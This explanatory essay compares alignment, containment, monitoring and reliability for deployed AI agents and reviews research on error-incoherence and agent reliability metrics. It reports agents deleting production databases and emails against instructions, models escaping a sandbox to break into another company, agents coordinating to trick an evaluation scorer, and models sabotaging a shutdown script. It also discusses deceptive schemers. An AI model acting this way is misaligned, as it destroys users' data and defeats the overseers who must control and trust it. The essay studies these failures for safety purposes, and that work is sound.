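# How alignment relates to containment, monitoring and reliability in deployed AI systems

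## What alignment, containment, monitoring and reliability each do

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools, often over many steps. A coding agent, for example, reads and edits a company's program files, runs commands and connects to other systems. An agent's safety in use depends partly on the model and partly on its surroundings. The developer, who trains the model, can shape what it tends to do (alignment). The deployer, who puts it to work in a product or an organisation, can limit what it can reach (containment) and watch what it does (monitoring). Both can work to make it do its job properly every time (reliability). People often use one of these terms when they mean another, which causes problems because a remedy for one kind of failure may do nothing about another.

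Suppose a company's coding agent can edit files and access the company's customer database, which the company does not want to lose.

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database (the live one its customers depend on) of PocketOS, a firm that makes software for car-rental businesses. According to the founder's account, reported by Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, the agent was working in a staging environment, a practice version of the system, when a login credential failed to match. It responded by deleting a storage volume, and this also deleted the live data, in about nine seconds. The hosting company, Railway, restored the data from off-site backups within half an hour of hearing from the founder, who described 30 hours of disruption.

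### Four ways to keep the database

Alignment is how far a model's aims and choices match what its developers and users intend. The word also refers to research on achieving that match. The company would be safe with an agent whose choices, in the situations it will meet, do not tend towards deleting customer records or towards some other goal that deleting them would serve. A misaligned model systematically pursues something other than what its developers and users intend. Suppose training rewarded the agent for passing software tests, and it deletes the records because the tests pass more easily on an empty database. That agent is misaligned, even if it carries out the deletion without error.

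The company can also make it impossible for the agent to delete the database, for example by giving it a login that can read records but not remove them, or no login at all. This is containment, which means limits on what a model can reach or change, enforced outside the model, whatever the model tries to do. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) compare such limits to a reactor's control rods, which drop under gravity when operators lose active control, and to a relief valve, which opens at a set pressure regardless of the cause. The engineer treats the model as a source of arbitrary actions and considers only what the surrounding software lets through. This works for deletions, which have to pass through that software, but not for a false sentence in a report about the database. Moon and Varshney's guarantee does not cover truthfulness.

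An instruction does not contain an agent that is still able to disobey it. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit wiped a live database during a "code and action freeze", losing data on more than 1,200 executives. The freeze was supposed to prevent any change to live systems, but the agent could still make changes.

Monitoring means observing a system's actions, outputs or written reasoning so that people or other software can stop or correct harm. Even if the agent can delete the database and has started to do so, someone may stop it in time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists filters, event loggers and anomaly detectors among the tools. Where the tool sits matters because there may be little time to intervene, as at PocketOS, where there were nine seconds. A filter that holds every deletion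 until an engineer approves it can save the database, while a log that someone reads in the evening can only help to repair the loss.

Reliability addresses the case of the agent that deletes the database by mistake. It means behaving consistently, coping with small changes and faults, and failing in predictable ways. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes such a mistake. A junction is a link that makes one folder appear inside another, so a program that mishandles it can delete files unrelated to its task. In another case, in February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an agent to take no action in her email without approval. According to People Managing People, a trade publication, the agent ran out of room for its working history and summarised it, and the summary left out her instruction.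 The agent had behaved well for weeks on a smaller practice inbox. Her typed orders to stop had no effect, and it deleted a few hundred emails before she reached the computer and killed the process by hand.

PocketOS seems to have lacked all four protections. The agent took a destructive step that nobody had requested, its access token had full permissions, no confirmation step was required, and the agent wrongly guessed that the deletion would affect only the practice version. Railway's chief executive confirmed the token and the missing safeguard on deletion. But the wrong guess comes from the agent's own explanation, which the founder asked for afterwards, and a model's account of its past behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it. The failure of containment is therefore clear, but it is still uncertain whether the agent attempted the deletion because of a failure of alignment or of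 reliability.

### Trying to do the right thing, and succeeding

Some sources divide the subject differently. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts human approval, audit logs and the detection of suspicious behaviour as parts of containment. Casper and Mindermann use "control" for monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed. Other researchers reserve "AI control" for containment and monitoring designed to work even if the model has harmful aims. *Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability* (2026) treats the ability to stop or redirect a running system as a property to test separately from alignment. These differences are mostly about labels, but there is a more serious disagreement over whether reliability is part of alignment.

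Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, identify three ideals behind the word "alignment". Under the ideal they call Task Reliability, alignment means carrying out the tasks people set, and any shortfall from the most competent possible output is a degree of misalignment. Much work on language models uses the word this way, including work on reducing hallucinations (confident false statements). By that standard, the agent that mishandled the junctions was misaligned. Casper and Mindermann give a practical reason to define alignment by behaviour. Scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have, so in practice researchers work on making AI "behave as intended".

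Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) defines alignment differently. It calls an AI aligned with an operator, H, if the AI "is trying to do what H wants it to do". In Christiano's example, an assistant believes H likes apples and goes out to buy some, but H prefers oranges. The assistant has failed but is still aligned, because it was trying to do what H wants. More knowledge would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. Putting a model "in a really secure box" is not alignment either, because the box manages a difference in aims without removing it. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano used the more specific name "intent alignment".

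If an engineer asks the coding agent to clear out old test data, and the agent sincerely mistakes the live customer table for test data, it is intent-aligned but incompetent. Christiano separated intent alignment from competence because problems of competence seemed much less urgent and would probably need quite different techniques. Jha and colleagues' distinction between harms caused by incompetence and harms caused by misdirected competence points to another reason. Making fewer mistakes helps when the agent's aims are good but may help it do damage when they are bad, so researchers worried about AI takeover can object to an improvement in accuracy that others would count as progress in alignment.

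The narrow definition is hard to apply because nobody can directly observe what a system is trying to do. Christiano called the definition "extremely imprecise" and granted that both "trying" and "what H wants" still needed clarifying. A table deleted by a system that misunderstood its instructions looks much like one deleted by a system that wasn't trying to follow them. Repeated trials help somewhat because they let researchers measure error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency between runs rather than from repeating the same mistake. But a consistent error can still come from a misunderstanding.

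Specialists disagree even over cases with plenty of evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sandbox (an isolated computing environment with restricted access) during a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At an industry panel covered by People Managing People, Spencer Whitman of the testing firm Gray Swan said that the models had done what they were told, which was to hack aggressively, and that the containment was too weak. Jon Kutasov, who works on alignment training at Anthropic, replied that a model would have understood that breaking into an unrelated company was not the intended route. Both explanations can be true, because a model can overstep what its users plainly meant while in a sandbox that is also too weak to hold it.

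John Buyers, a lawyer on the same panel, said that alignment is work for the companies that own the models, and that everyone else has to "govern the model". The company with the coding agent cannot retrain the agent, but it can decide which login the agent gets and who approves a deletion.

### Meeting the intent and avoiding harm

Suppose the company's managers tell the agent to delete the records of every customer who has bought nothing for two years, to save on storage. The agent deletes exactly those records, and some of the customers can then no longer prove they hold a warranty. The agent did what its users intended and made no mistake. Its permissions allowed the deletion, and the monitor let it pass because the managers had ordered it.

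Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objected to equating alignment with safety. Engineers distinguish system requirements, which state what a system must do to satisfy its stakeholders, from safety requirements, which exist to prevent harm. Khlaaf treats value alignment as a kind of system requirement. For an automated car, getting into the correct lane for a turn is a system requirement. A safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user to accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car can meet the first requirement and still endanger other road users, so safety engineers look for hazards in systems that work as specified as well as in systems that break down. Reliability does not guarantee safety either, because a reliable agent will also carry out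 harmful instructions.

A defender of alignment can answer that good intentions include not harming third parties. Some usage already includes this. Under the ideal that Jha and colleagues call Social Judiciousness, a system is misaligned if it creates or worsens undesirable social trends, even when it works as its designers wished. Khlaaf replies that well-meant specifications also have unforeseen consequences, so someone must assess the risks however good the intent. This seems right. With a broader definition, we could call the warranty case misalignment, but we would still have to find the harm. And if alignment means matching what developers and users intend, the objection holds outright, because the warranty holders are neither. Containment might have protected them if the limit had come from outside, such as from a law on keeping records, but limits that the managers set for themselves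 will usually permit what the managers want.

### Expected harm as a product

A simple formula shows where each kind of work takes effect:

expected harm = number of tasks × rate of harmful attempts × chance that an attempt is not stopped × damage done

An "attempt" here is any action that would do harm if it went through, whether it comes from a wrong aim, a mistake or an order. If the company counted only departures from its own intentions, the warranty case would not count. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, likewise covers harm that intended behaviour or misuse can cause without any technical failure.

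The formula's structure comes from older risk analysis. In the FAIR Institute's *The FAIR Model* (2017), a standard model for information security, risk combines how often losses occur with how large they are. One component of the frequency is vulnerability, which is the "not stopped" term in the formula. The Center for Internet Security's *FAIR* explains vulnerability as the percentage of threat events that turn into losses.

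In a hypothetical example, the agent does 10,000 tasks a year. In 4 of them it attempts something that would destroy customer records, once because it has the wrong aim and three times by mistake. Half of these attempts succeed, and each successful one costs $50,000. The expected loss is 10,000 × 0.0004 × 0.5 × $50,000, or $100,000 a year. Each row below changes only one thing.

| Kind of work | Factor it changes | Change in the example | Expected yearly loss |
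|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Rate of attempts, through wrong aims | From 1 attempt a year to 0 | $75,000 |
| Reliability | Rate of attempts, through mistakes | From 3 attempts a year to 1 | $50,000 |
| Monitoring | Chance that an attempt is not stopped | From 1 in 2 to 1 in 10 | $20,000 |
| Containment | Damage done | From $50,000 to $5,000, as the agent reaches fewer records | $10,000 |

The ranking only reflects the numbers chosen. With three attempts from wrong aims and one from a mistake, perfect alignment would save $75,000 instead of $25,000. The assignment of factors is also slightly too simple, because containment can stop an attempt outright, as a read-only login does, as well as limit the potential damage. Monitoring can also reduce damage after the event. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), whether a loss can be reversed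 depends on the chance of detecting it times the chance of repairing it once detected.

The deployer chooses the number of tasks, and none of the four directly changes it. Because tasks vary in length, the same paper uses a hazard per step, meaning the chance of a harmful action at each step. If that chance is one in a thousand at every step, a task of 100 steps has a 9.5% chance of at least one harmful action, and a task of 200 steps has an 18.1% chance. The paper describes this growth as faster than proportional. With a constant hazard, it is slightly slower than proportional, so the paper's description is correct only if the hazard rises as the task goes on.

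The rate of attempts is the hardest factor to estimate. Harmful actions are rare, so there is little data to estimate it from, and Khlaaf points out that software failures are systematic, not random, so the same conditions cause the same failure again. The rate of four in 10,000 is an average over the tasks the agent happened to get, and a new kind of task can change it suddenly.

The factors also depend on one another. *R-BED* conditions each factor on the whole configured system, whereas earlier work assumed that the probability of failure does not depend on how much the deployer automates. A misaligned agent may make more harmful attempts and also choose the ones a monitor is likely to miss. An intruder who suppresses the logs makes recovery least likely when the damage is greatest. Sometimes a single cause disables several safeguards together, which engineers call a common-cause failure.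 A company that measures the four factors separately and multiplies them can therefore greatly underestimate the risk.

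## Wrong aims and erratic behaviour as causes of failure

When an AI agent deletes a customer database, running it again with the same instructions and files can help engineers find the cause. If it deletes the database every time, the cause is something stable, such as a wrong aim or a false belief about which table holds the test data. If it leaves the database intact on the next nine runs, its behaviour is erratic, and training it to pursue a different aim may not help.

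Researchers who worry about AI takeover usually imagine an agent that consistently and competently pursues a wrong goal over a long period. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) called this consistency "supercoherence" and questioned whether intelligence brings it. Humans are very intelligent but often inconsistent and self-undermining, "a hot mess", and smarter machines might be the same. The supporting evidence was a survey of 15 people. Four of them listed 60 entities (machine learning models, organisms, well-known people and institutions), five ranked the list by intelligence, and six ranked it by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

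Impressions from 15 people are weak evidence about AI, so *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, measured how consistently models fail.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Run an agent many times on the same task and score each run. Bias is the distance between the average result and the correct one, and variance is the scatter of the individual runs around their average. With squared error, the two add up exactly:

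error = bias² + variance

Statisticians usually apply this formula to a model that they retrain many times. Hägele and colleagues instead keep one finished model and run it repeatedly, so the variance comes from the randomness in its output and, in some tests, from changes to the examples in its prompt. They then define

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

with variance and error each summed over all the tasks. A value of 0 means that every error repeats itself. A value near 1 means that almost none do.

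Suppose two agents each have ten tasks, with a success scored as 1 and a failure as 0. Agent A always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails the tenth. Its result on any given task never varies, so its variance is 0, and its whole error of 0.1 comes from the tenth task. Agent B succeeds 90% of the time on every task. Its average result is 0.9, 0.1 short of the target, so its bias² is 0.01. Its variance is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09.

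| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bias² | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.09 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.9 |
| Success rate, one run | 90% | 90% |
| Success rate, majority of three runs | 90% | 97.2% |

For pass-or-fail results, error-incoherence is the chance that an agent would succeed if it retried a randomly chosen task from among its failures. That chance is 0 for Agent A and 0.9 for Agent B. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so the ratio of variance to error is p.

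### When repetition helps

Taking the majority result of three runs gives Agent B a 97.2% success rate, the combined chance that all three runs succeed (0.729) or exactly two do (0.243). Agent A stays at 90%, because all three of its runs fail on the tenth task. Repetition therefore helps only with errors that vary between runs.

Even an inconsistent agent gains from voting on a pass-or-fail task only if it is right more than half the time. At a success rate of 40%, a majority of three is right only 35.2% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes the same effect in language models, where further samples strengthen the wrong vote if the model's most likely answer is wrong. This is common on hard questions. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites a measurement on graduate-level science problems in which voting lowered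 accuracy on 56.6% of them for one model and 65.7% for another.

The calculation for Agent B also assumes that its runs fail independently. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), which used models to predict individual people's votes, shows that this can be far from true. Claude predicted the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and Llama did so for 84–90%. Using five runs instead of one made no statistically significant difference to the error for the worst-served group of voters.

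Voting raises a further problem for agents, because their runs have effects. If Agent B's failure is deleting the database, three live runs raise the chance of at least one deletion from 10% to 27.1%, instead of reducing the risk to 2.8%. Hägele and colleagues make the same reservation, since it is usually impossible to reset the world between attempts. A deployer can still use repetition by asking the agent for three proposals and carrying out an action only if at least two of them contain it. This works if errors in the proposals are independent and nothing takes effect before the comparison.

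### What the study found

Hägele and colleagues used five kinds of task:

- GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions
- MMLU, a set of general-knowledge questions
- SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs reported faults in real software and unit tests check the repair
- safety questions, for example about whether the model would accept being disconnected
- a synthetic task, in which small models imitate an optimiser (a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function)

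They collected at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family. For GPQA and MMLU, they put ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and ran each question three times with each set. For SWE-bench, they ran each of the 500 tasks 30 times.

The clearest result is that, in every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer. Models usually reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. The researchers therefore also compared runs on the same question. Runs above the median length had much higher error-incoherence than those below it, although both groups were about equally accurate. The same was true of SWE-bench runs with more actions.

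This doesn't show that thinking for longer makes a model erratic, because error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4 when the researchers gave them a larger reasoning budget. A long run may instead be a symptom of a model struggling with a problem, which leads it to write more and to reach a different result each time. An unusually long run is still a reason for a deployer to check the result.

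Other experiments disagree about how reasoning affects consistency. Althoubi switched the reasoning mode on and off in the same Qwen3 models and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. They matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the 32-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematics problems, the rate rose from 0.30 to 0.49. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and voting recovered about a quarter of the available accuracy on those problems in either mode. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found the opposite pattern when it tested 38 models on a graduate economics exam with a misleading passage added to some questions. With the passage added, models without a reasoning mode repeated the same wrong answer more consistently, while the answers of models that reason by default varied. Althoubi's comparison is better controlled, because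 the models that took the exam differ in much more than reasoning. But Althoubi tested only two fairly small models.

Model size had no consistent effect on error-incoherence. In the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence fell with size on easy MMLU questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, a trend that Hägele and colleagues call noisy. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than size did.

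The synthetic task gave a clearer trend. The team trained models with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict an optimiser's next step, then let each model take 2,048 steps from its own predictions. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers interpret this as learning the right target before learning to pursue it reliably. The variance here was between runs from different starting points, which makes it somewhat different from the kind that the two agents illustrate. The models always took their most probable step, so repeating a run from the same starting point would have produced the same path and would not have reduced the variance.

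### Whether larger models are more erratic

The abstract's claim that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings" drew the most criticism. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objected that in most experiments coherence stayed the same or increased with size. For Google's Gemma 3 models, for instance, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of MMLU questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. Hägele and colleagues' revised summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog now describes the relationship between incoherence and model intelligence as "inconsistent".

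Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a deeper problem with the measure. For multiple-choice questions, the study used a logarithmic version of the decomposition instead of squared error. Its "average answer" is a geometric mean, which for single-letter answers falls almost entirely on the most common letter. If that letter is correct, the bias nearly vanishes and every miss counts as variance. A model that is right eight times out of nine therefore scores 1.000 for incoherence, the maximum, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125. A model that spreads its answers evenly over three options scores 0.940, so it counts as less incoherent than the model that is right eight times out of nine.

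Over a set of questions, the score is roughly the number of answers that depart from the model's usual answer, divided by the number that are wrong. Suppose a small model answers ten questions ten times each. It gives the same wrong answer every time to five of them and is right 80% of the time on the rest. Ten of its 100 answers depart from its usual ones and 60 are wrong, so it scores 0.17. A larger model always gets the first five questions right and is right 90% of the time on the others. Five of its answers are wrong, and those same five are the ones that depart from its usual answers, so it scores 1.0. The larger model departs from its usual answers half as often as the small one, but its score is six times as high.

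Squared error has the same tendency, though less sharply (the two scores would be 0.13 and 0.9), so the choice of formula is not the whole explanation. Any measure of the share of error due to variance will rise when a model stops making its consistent mistakes.

Graham and colleagues reanalysed the study's data using four other measures of inconsistency, such as how often two answers to the same question differ. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four fell from the smallest model to the largest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Larger models were less erratic in the ordinary sense, even where their error-incoherence rose.

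Hägele and colleagues said that a model can make fewer errors and still have higher error-incoherence, because they meant to measure the composition of error, not its amount. That defence is partly fair, since a deployer deciding whether to pay for retries wants to know the composition. But "larger models are more incoherent" sounds like a claim about behaviour, and the data do not support that claim. In a reply to *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, one of the study's authors later accepted that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

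This criticism is less of a problem for the result on length. Models are less accurate on the questions they reason about for longest, and lower accuracy tends to reduce the score, but the score still went up.

### From benchmark errors to industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues infer that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They don't regard such an AI as safe, but they conclude that researchers should worry relatively more about flaws in the goals that developers train for, including reward hacking (scoring well in ways the developer did not intend), and relatively less about restraining an AI that perfectly optimises for some other goal.

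They also give a theoretical reason. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that each state of its text leads to the next, and almost none of the possible dynamical systems optimise a fixed goal. The critical essay on LessWrong replies that almost none of them produce grammatical English either, yet language models do because developers train them to. Developers are also working hard to build agents that stay on course through long tasks. The theoretical argument shows that consistency takes effort, but not whether developers will achieve it before or after they get the goals right. The case for industrial accidents therefore depends on the measurements, and inferring the conclusion from them has several problems.

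Consistent error often comes from ignorance. A model that picks the same wrong answer to a chemistry question on all 30 runs probably has the fact wrong. The smallest models in the synthetic task missed the target because they could not follow the path, not because they had a different aim. Bias therefore includes errors caused by wrong aims, missing knowledge, missing skill and misread instructions. If bias falls as models grow, the reason may only be that larger models know more, and wrong aims could remain just as common.

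False information can produce the same pattern in a deployed agent. In one group of incidents that Anthropic assessed in 2026, the company had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. An agent misinformed in this way could make the same harmful choice on every run without having a harmful aim.

An engineer can partly separate the two causes by supplying the missing information and running the task again. Graham and colleagues recount an experiment in which reasoning models often sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished their work, which looked like self-preservation. When other researchers clarified the ambiguous instructions to say that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing, most of the resistance disappeared. Resistance that persisted after the clarification would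 be better evidence of a wrong aim, though still not proof.

The size of the bias also depends on what the researcher counts as correct. Suppose the agent from the previous section empties the database on every run because its software tests then pass more easily. It makes no errors when measured against the tests, but it fails every time when measured against what the company wanted, and its error-incoherence is then 0. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developers intended. They expect the second part to dominate wherever developers specify objectives badly, but believe their own tasks had little of it because exam questions have correct answers. Many jobs that companies give to agents have no answer key, so the benchmarks probably understate the share of failures in deployment that are consistent.

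An agent that behaves inconsistently between runs can still pursue a bad aim with determination within a run. Suppose that in one run out of ten an agent decides to hide its mistakes from the engineers, and does so skilfully until the task ends. Its error-incoherence is 0.9, the same as Agent B's, even though it stays focused on its aim throughout the bad runs. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is also hard to describe as an industrial accident, because *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents coordinated for days to trick the scorer of their evaluation.

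Jakub, in notes on Sohl-Dickstein's original theory, argued that we should ask how much influence a system has on its surroundings and whether people can choose the outcome it pushes towards, rather than how coherent it is. A large company may be less coherent than a thermostat, but it can do far more damage.

The worst failures may also be rare. If an agent does something on one run in a thousand, 30 samples of a question have only a 3% chance of including it. Some failures would not show up in any number of samples. The LessWrong essay objects that the study assumes away deceptive schemers, models that behave well during tests in order to pursue their own aims later. A schemer is consistent, so its failures would count as bias, but only if the test included the occasion on which it acts. Otherwise, all of its measured error, whether bias or variance, comes from honest mistakes.

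Error-incoherence also gives errors of the same size equal weight, whatever damage they do. If an agent makes 99 random mistakes in a year, costing $100 each, and commits one deliberate theft of $1 million, the random mistakes are 99% of its failures but about 1% of the loss. The study's main result could therefore hold for almost all of an agent's failures and still be a poor guide to which ones a company should spend money preventing.

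Finally, the models in the study date from 2025. Graham and colleagues tested 16 chat models, including the 2026 models Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4. A model can vary its answers without contradicting itself, because a question is ambiguous or because it has no preference. When other researchers had GPT-4o choose between saving people of different nationalities and added a neutral option, it took that option every time. To count only real contradictions, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or clear-cut answers, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers, and asked each one 20 times. Another model sorted the answers into incompatible positions. The chat models held an average of 1.06 positions per question, and each gave fully compatible answers to between 71% and 94% of the questions.

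Models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned did much worse. One model trained on insecure code gave five incompatible identities when asked 20 times who it was. Researchers use such models as stand-ins for dangerous AI, but experiments on a model that describes itself so inconsistently may reveal little about one that steadily pursues a bad aim.

The good scores of the 2026 models do not contradict Hägele and colleagues' finding that inconsistency grows over long chains of reasoning and action. Graham and colleagues asked short questions, gave the models no tools, and allowed little or no reasoning. A model that gives the same sensible answer about drink-driving 20 times in a row can still become erratic in the third hour of a software task.

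## Measuring reliability and where it overlaps with alignment

Error-incoherence shows whether an agent's mistakes repeat. A company that wants to leave a coding agent running overnight also needs to know whether the agent still works when someone words the request differently, whether it can tell when it has failed, and how much damage its failures do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, 2026) proposes twelve metrics for these questions. It groups them under four dimensions that recur in the safety standards of industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

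| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Action mix | Whether runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| | Action order | Whether runs take their actions in the same order |
| | Resources | Whether cost and time stay steady between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools time out or return errors |
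| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats or tool names change |
| | Prompt | Accuracy when the wording of the task changes |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether tasks reported with 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
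| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they happen |

Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

### How the scores work

To measure outcome consistency, the researchers run each task several times and record the share of runs that succeed, p. Then

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if the runs split evenly. Agent A from the previous section scores 1.0, even though it always fails the same one of its ten tasks. Agent B, which has a 90% chance of succeeding at each task, scores 0.8², or 0.64. A company might well prefer Agent A, because engineers can find the one task it fails and give that task to someone else.

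A perfectly consistent system can therefore be consistently wrong, and some real models come fairly close. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that the 2024 model had an accuracy of only 20.5% on a set of customer-service tasks but an outcome consistency of 0.761, meaning it mostly failed the same tasks each time.

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, which slightly overstates an erratic agent's consistency. Five runs often miss Agent B's occasional failure, so its measured score would average about 0.71. Outside readers found a larger fault in an earlier version of the formula. It gave 0 to any task whose runs did not all have the same outcome, so four successes out of five scored 0 instead of 0.36. Consistency figures from the first version of the paper are therefore not comparable with the current ones.

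Prompt robustness is a ratio:

prompt robustness = accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ accuracy with the original instructions, capped at 1

Another model, GPT-4o, wrote five rewordings of each task, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of real users. The score is the agent's success rate on the reworded tasks divided by its success rate on the originals, so an agent that drops from 80% to 68% scores 0.85. The ratio compares only totals, so an agent that fails different tasks after the rewording, but not more tasks, still scores 1.

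For predictability, the researchers asked each agent to rate its confidence after it finished a task. With c as that confidence, from 0 to 1, and y as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure,

Brier score = 1 − average of (c − y)²

If Agents A and B report 90% confidence on everything, both score 0.91. An agent that reported 100% after every success and 0% after every failure would score 1. An agent that always reported 100% would get a score equal to its accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues intend their metrics to be independent of accuracy, but this score can rise with accuracy even when the agent gets no better at judging whether it has succeeded.

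The safety score combines the two safety metrics:

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity score)

The first bracket is the share of tasks with a violation, and the second is the average severity of the worst violation in each of those tasks. A mild violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a grave one as 1. Multiplying the two brackets gives frequency times damage, as in the formula for expected harm. In Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the model has a compliance of 0.936 and a harm severity score of 0.400. It broke a rule in 6.4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.6, so its safety score is 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or 0.962.

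The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because the violations that matter most are rare. An agent that behaves safely on 99% of tasks and causes a catastrophe on the other 1% has a safety score of 0.99. If safety made up a quarter of the average, those catastrophes would lower the overall score by only 0.0025, and a small gain in consistency would offset the drop. The researchers instead treat safety as a hard constraint, so high scores on the other measures cannot make up for a lower safety score.

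Scoring safety separately solves only part of the problem, because the safety score is itself an average. A grave violation counts just four times as much as a mild one, so an agent that destroys a database in one task out of 100 gets the same score as an agent that makes a minor error in four out of 100. A deployer would do better to read the list of violations than to rely on the score.

### What 15 models scored

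Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent deals with simulated airline customers who want refunds or booking changes. The researchers kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the rest.

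Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's results page, still listed the same 15 models in late November 2026. The newest are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results do not cover models released in the second half of the year.

Across the two benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate agent ranks third for reliability, and two agents with accuracies of 27.6% and 46.7% have the same reliability score of 0.76. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in capability brought only small gains in reliability. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

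The gap is real but smaller than it looks. From the worst agent to the best, the error rate falls by 76% (from 83.3% to 20.0%) and the shortfall from perfect reliability falls by 58% (from 0.31 to 0.13). Weak agents also already score high on some metrics. The last-ranked agent scores 1.00 for coping with faults and 0.80 for outcome consistency, which leaves better agents little room to score higher.

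In *New Paper*, an essay about an earlier round of results, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly. If the trend in those results continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in three years. The researchers don't believe this projection, because they expect moving from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as moving from 90% to 99%.

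The dimensions improved unevenly. Calibration improved noticeably, and recent models broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained their most common violation. Consistency improved little. Most models already handled faults and format changes well, but rewording the task still hurt the performance of several, especially on GAIA. Predictability rises from 0.43 for the last-ranked agent to 0.84 for the top-ranked one, consistency from 0.72 to 0.82, and robustness from 0.92 to 0.94. Predictability thus accounts for more than three quarters of the difference in overall reliability, partly because higher accuracy improves the Brier score.

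Better calibration also didn't make confidence much more useful for identifying individual failures. An agent that succeeds on about 70% of its tasks can be well calibrated by reporting 70% confidence on every task, which gives no indication of which ones failed. Discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates successes from failures, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, most models' confidence was almost useless for choosing which results to trust, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

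Larger models generally did better on calibration, robustness and safety, but smaller ones were often equally or more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a task and so varies more between runs. The formula for outcome consistency may explain part of the pattern, because an agent that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time falls from 1 to 0 on that task, even though it has become more useful. The tracker's figures fit this explanation, with outcome consistency of 0.80 for the agent with 16.7% accuracy, 0.55 for one with 50.3%, and 0.87 for one with 79.0%.

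### Obeying rules and reporting confidence

Rabanser and colleagues exclude value alignment and adversarial attacks from their study, and they use "safety" to mean only that failures stay within tolerable bounds. Some of their metrics still measure things alignment researchers want. Compliance measures whether an agent obeys stated constraints, and the predictability metrics measure whether it reports its confidence truthfully. Steady costs and fault tolerance have little to do with alignment.

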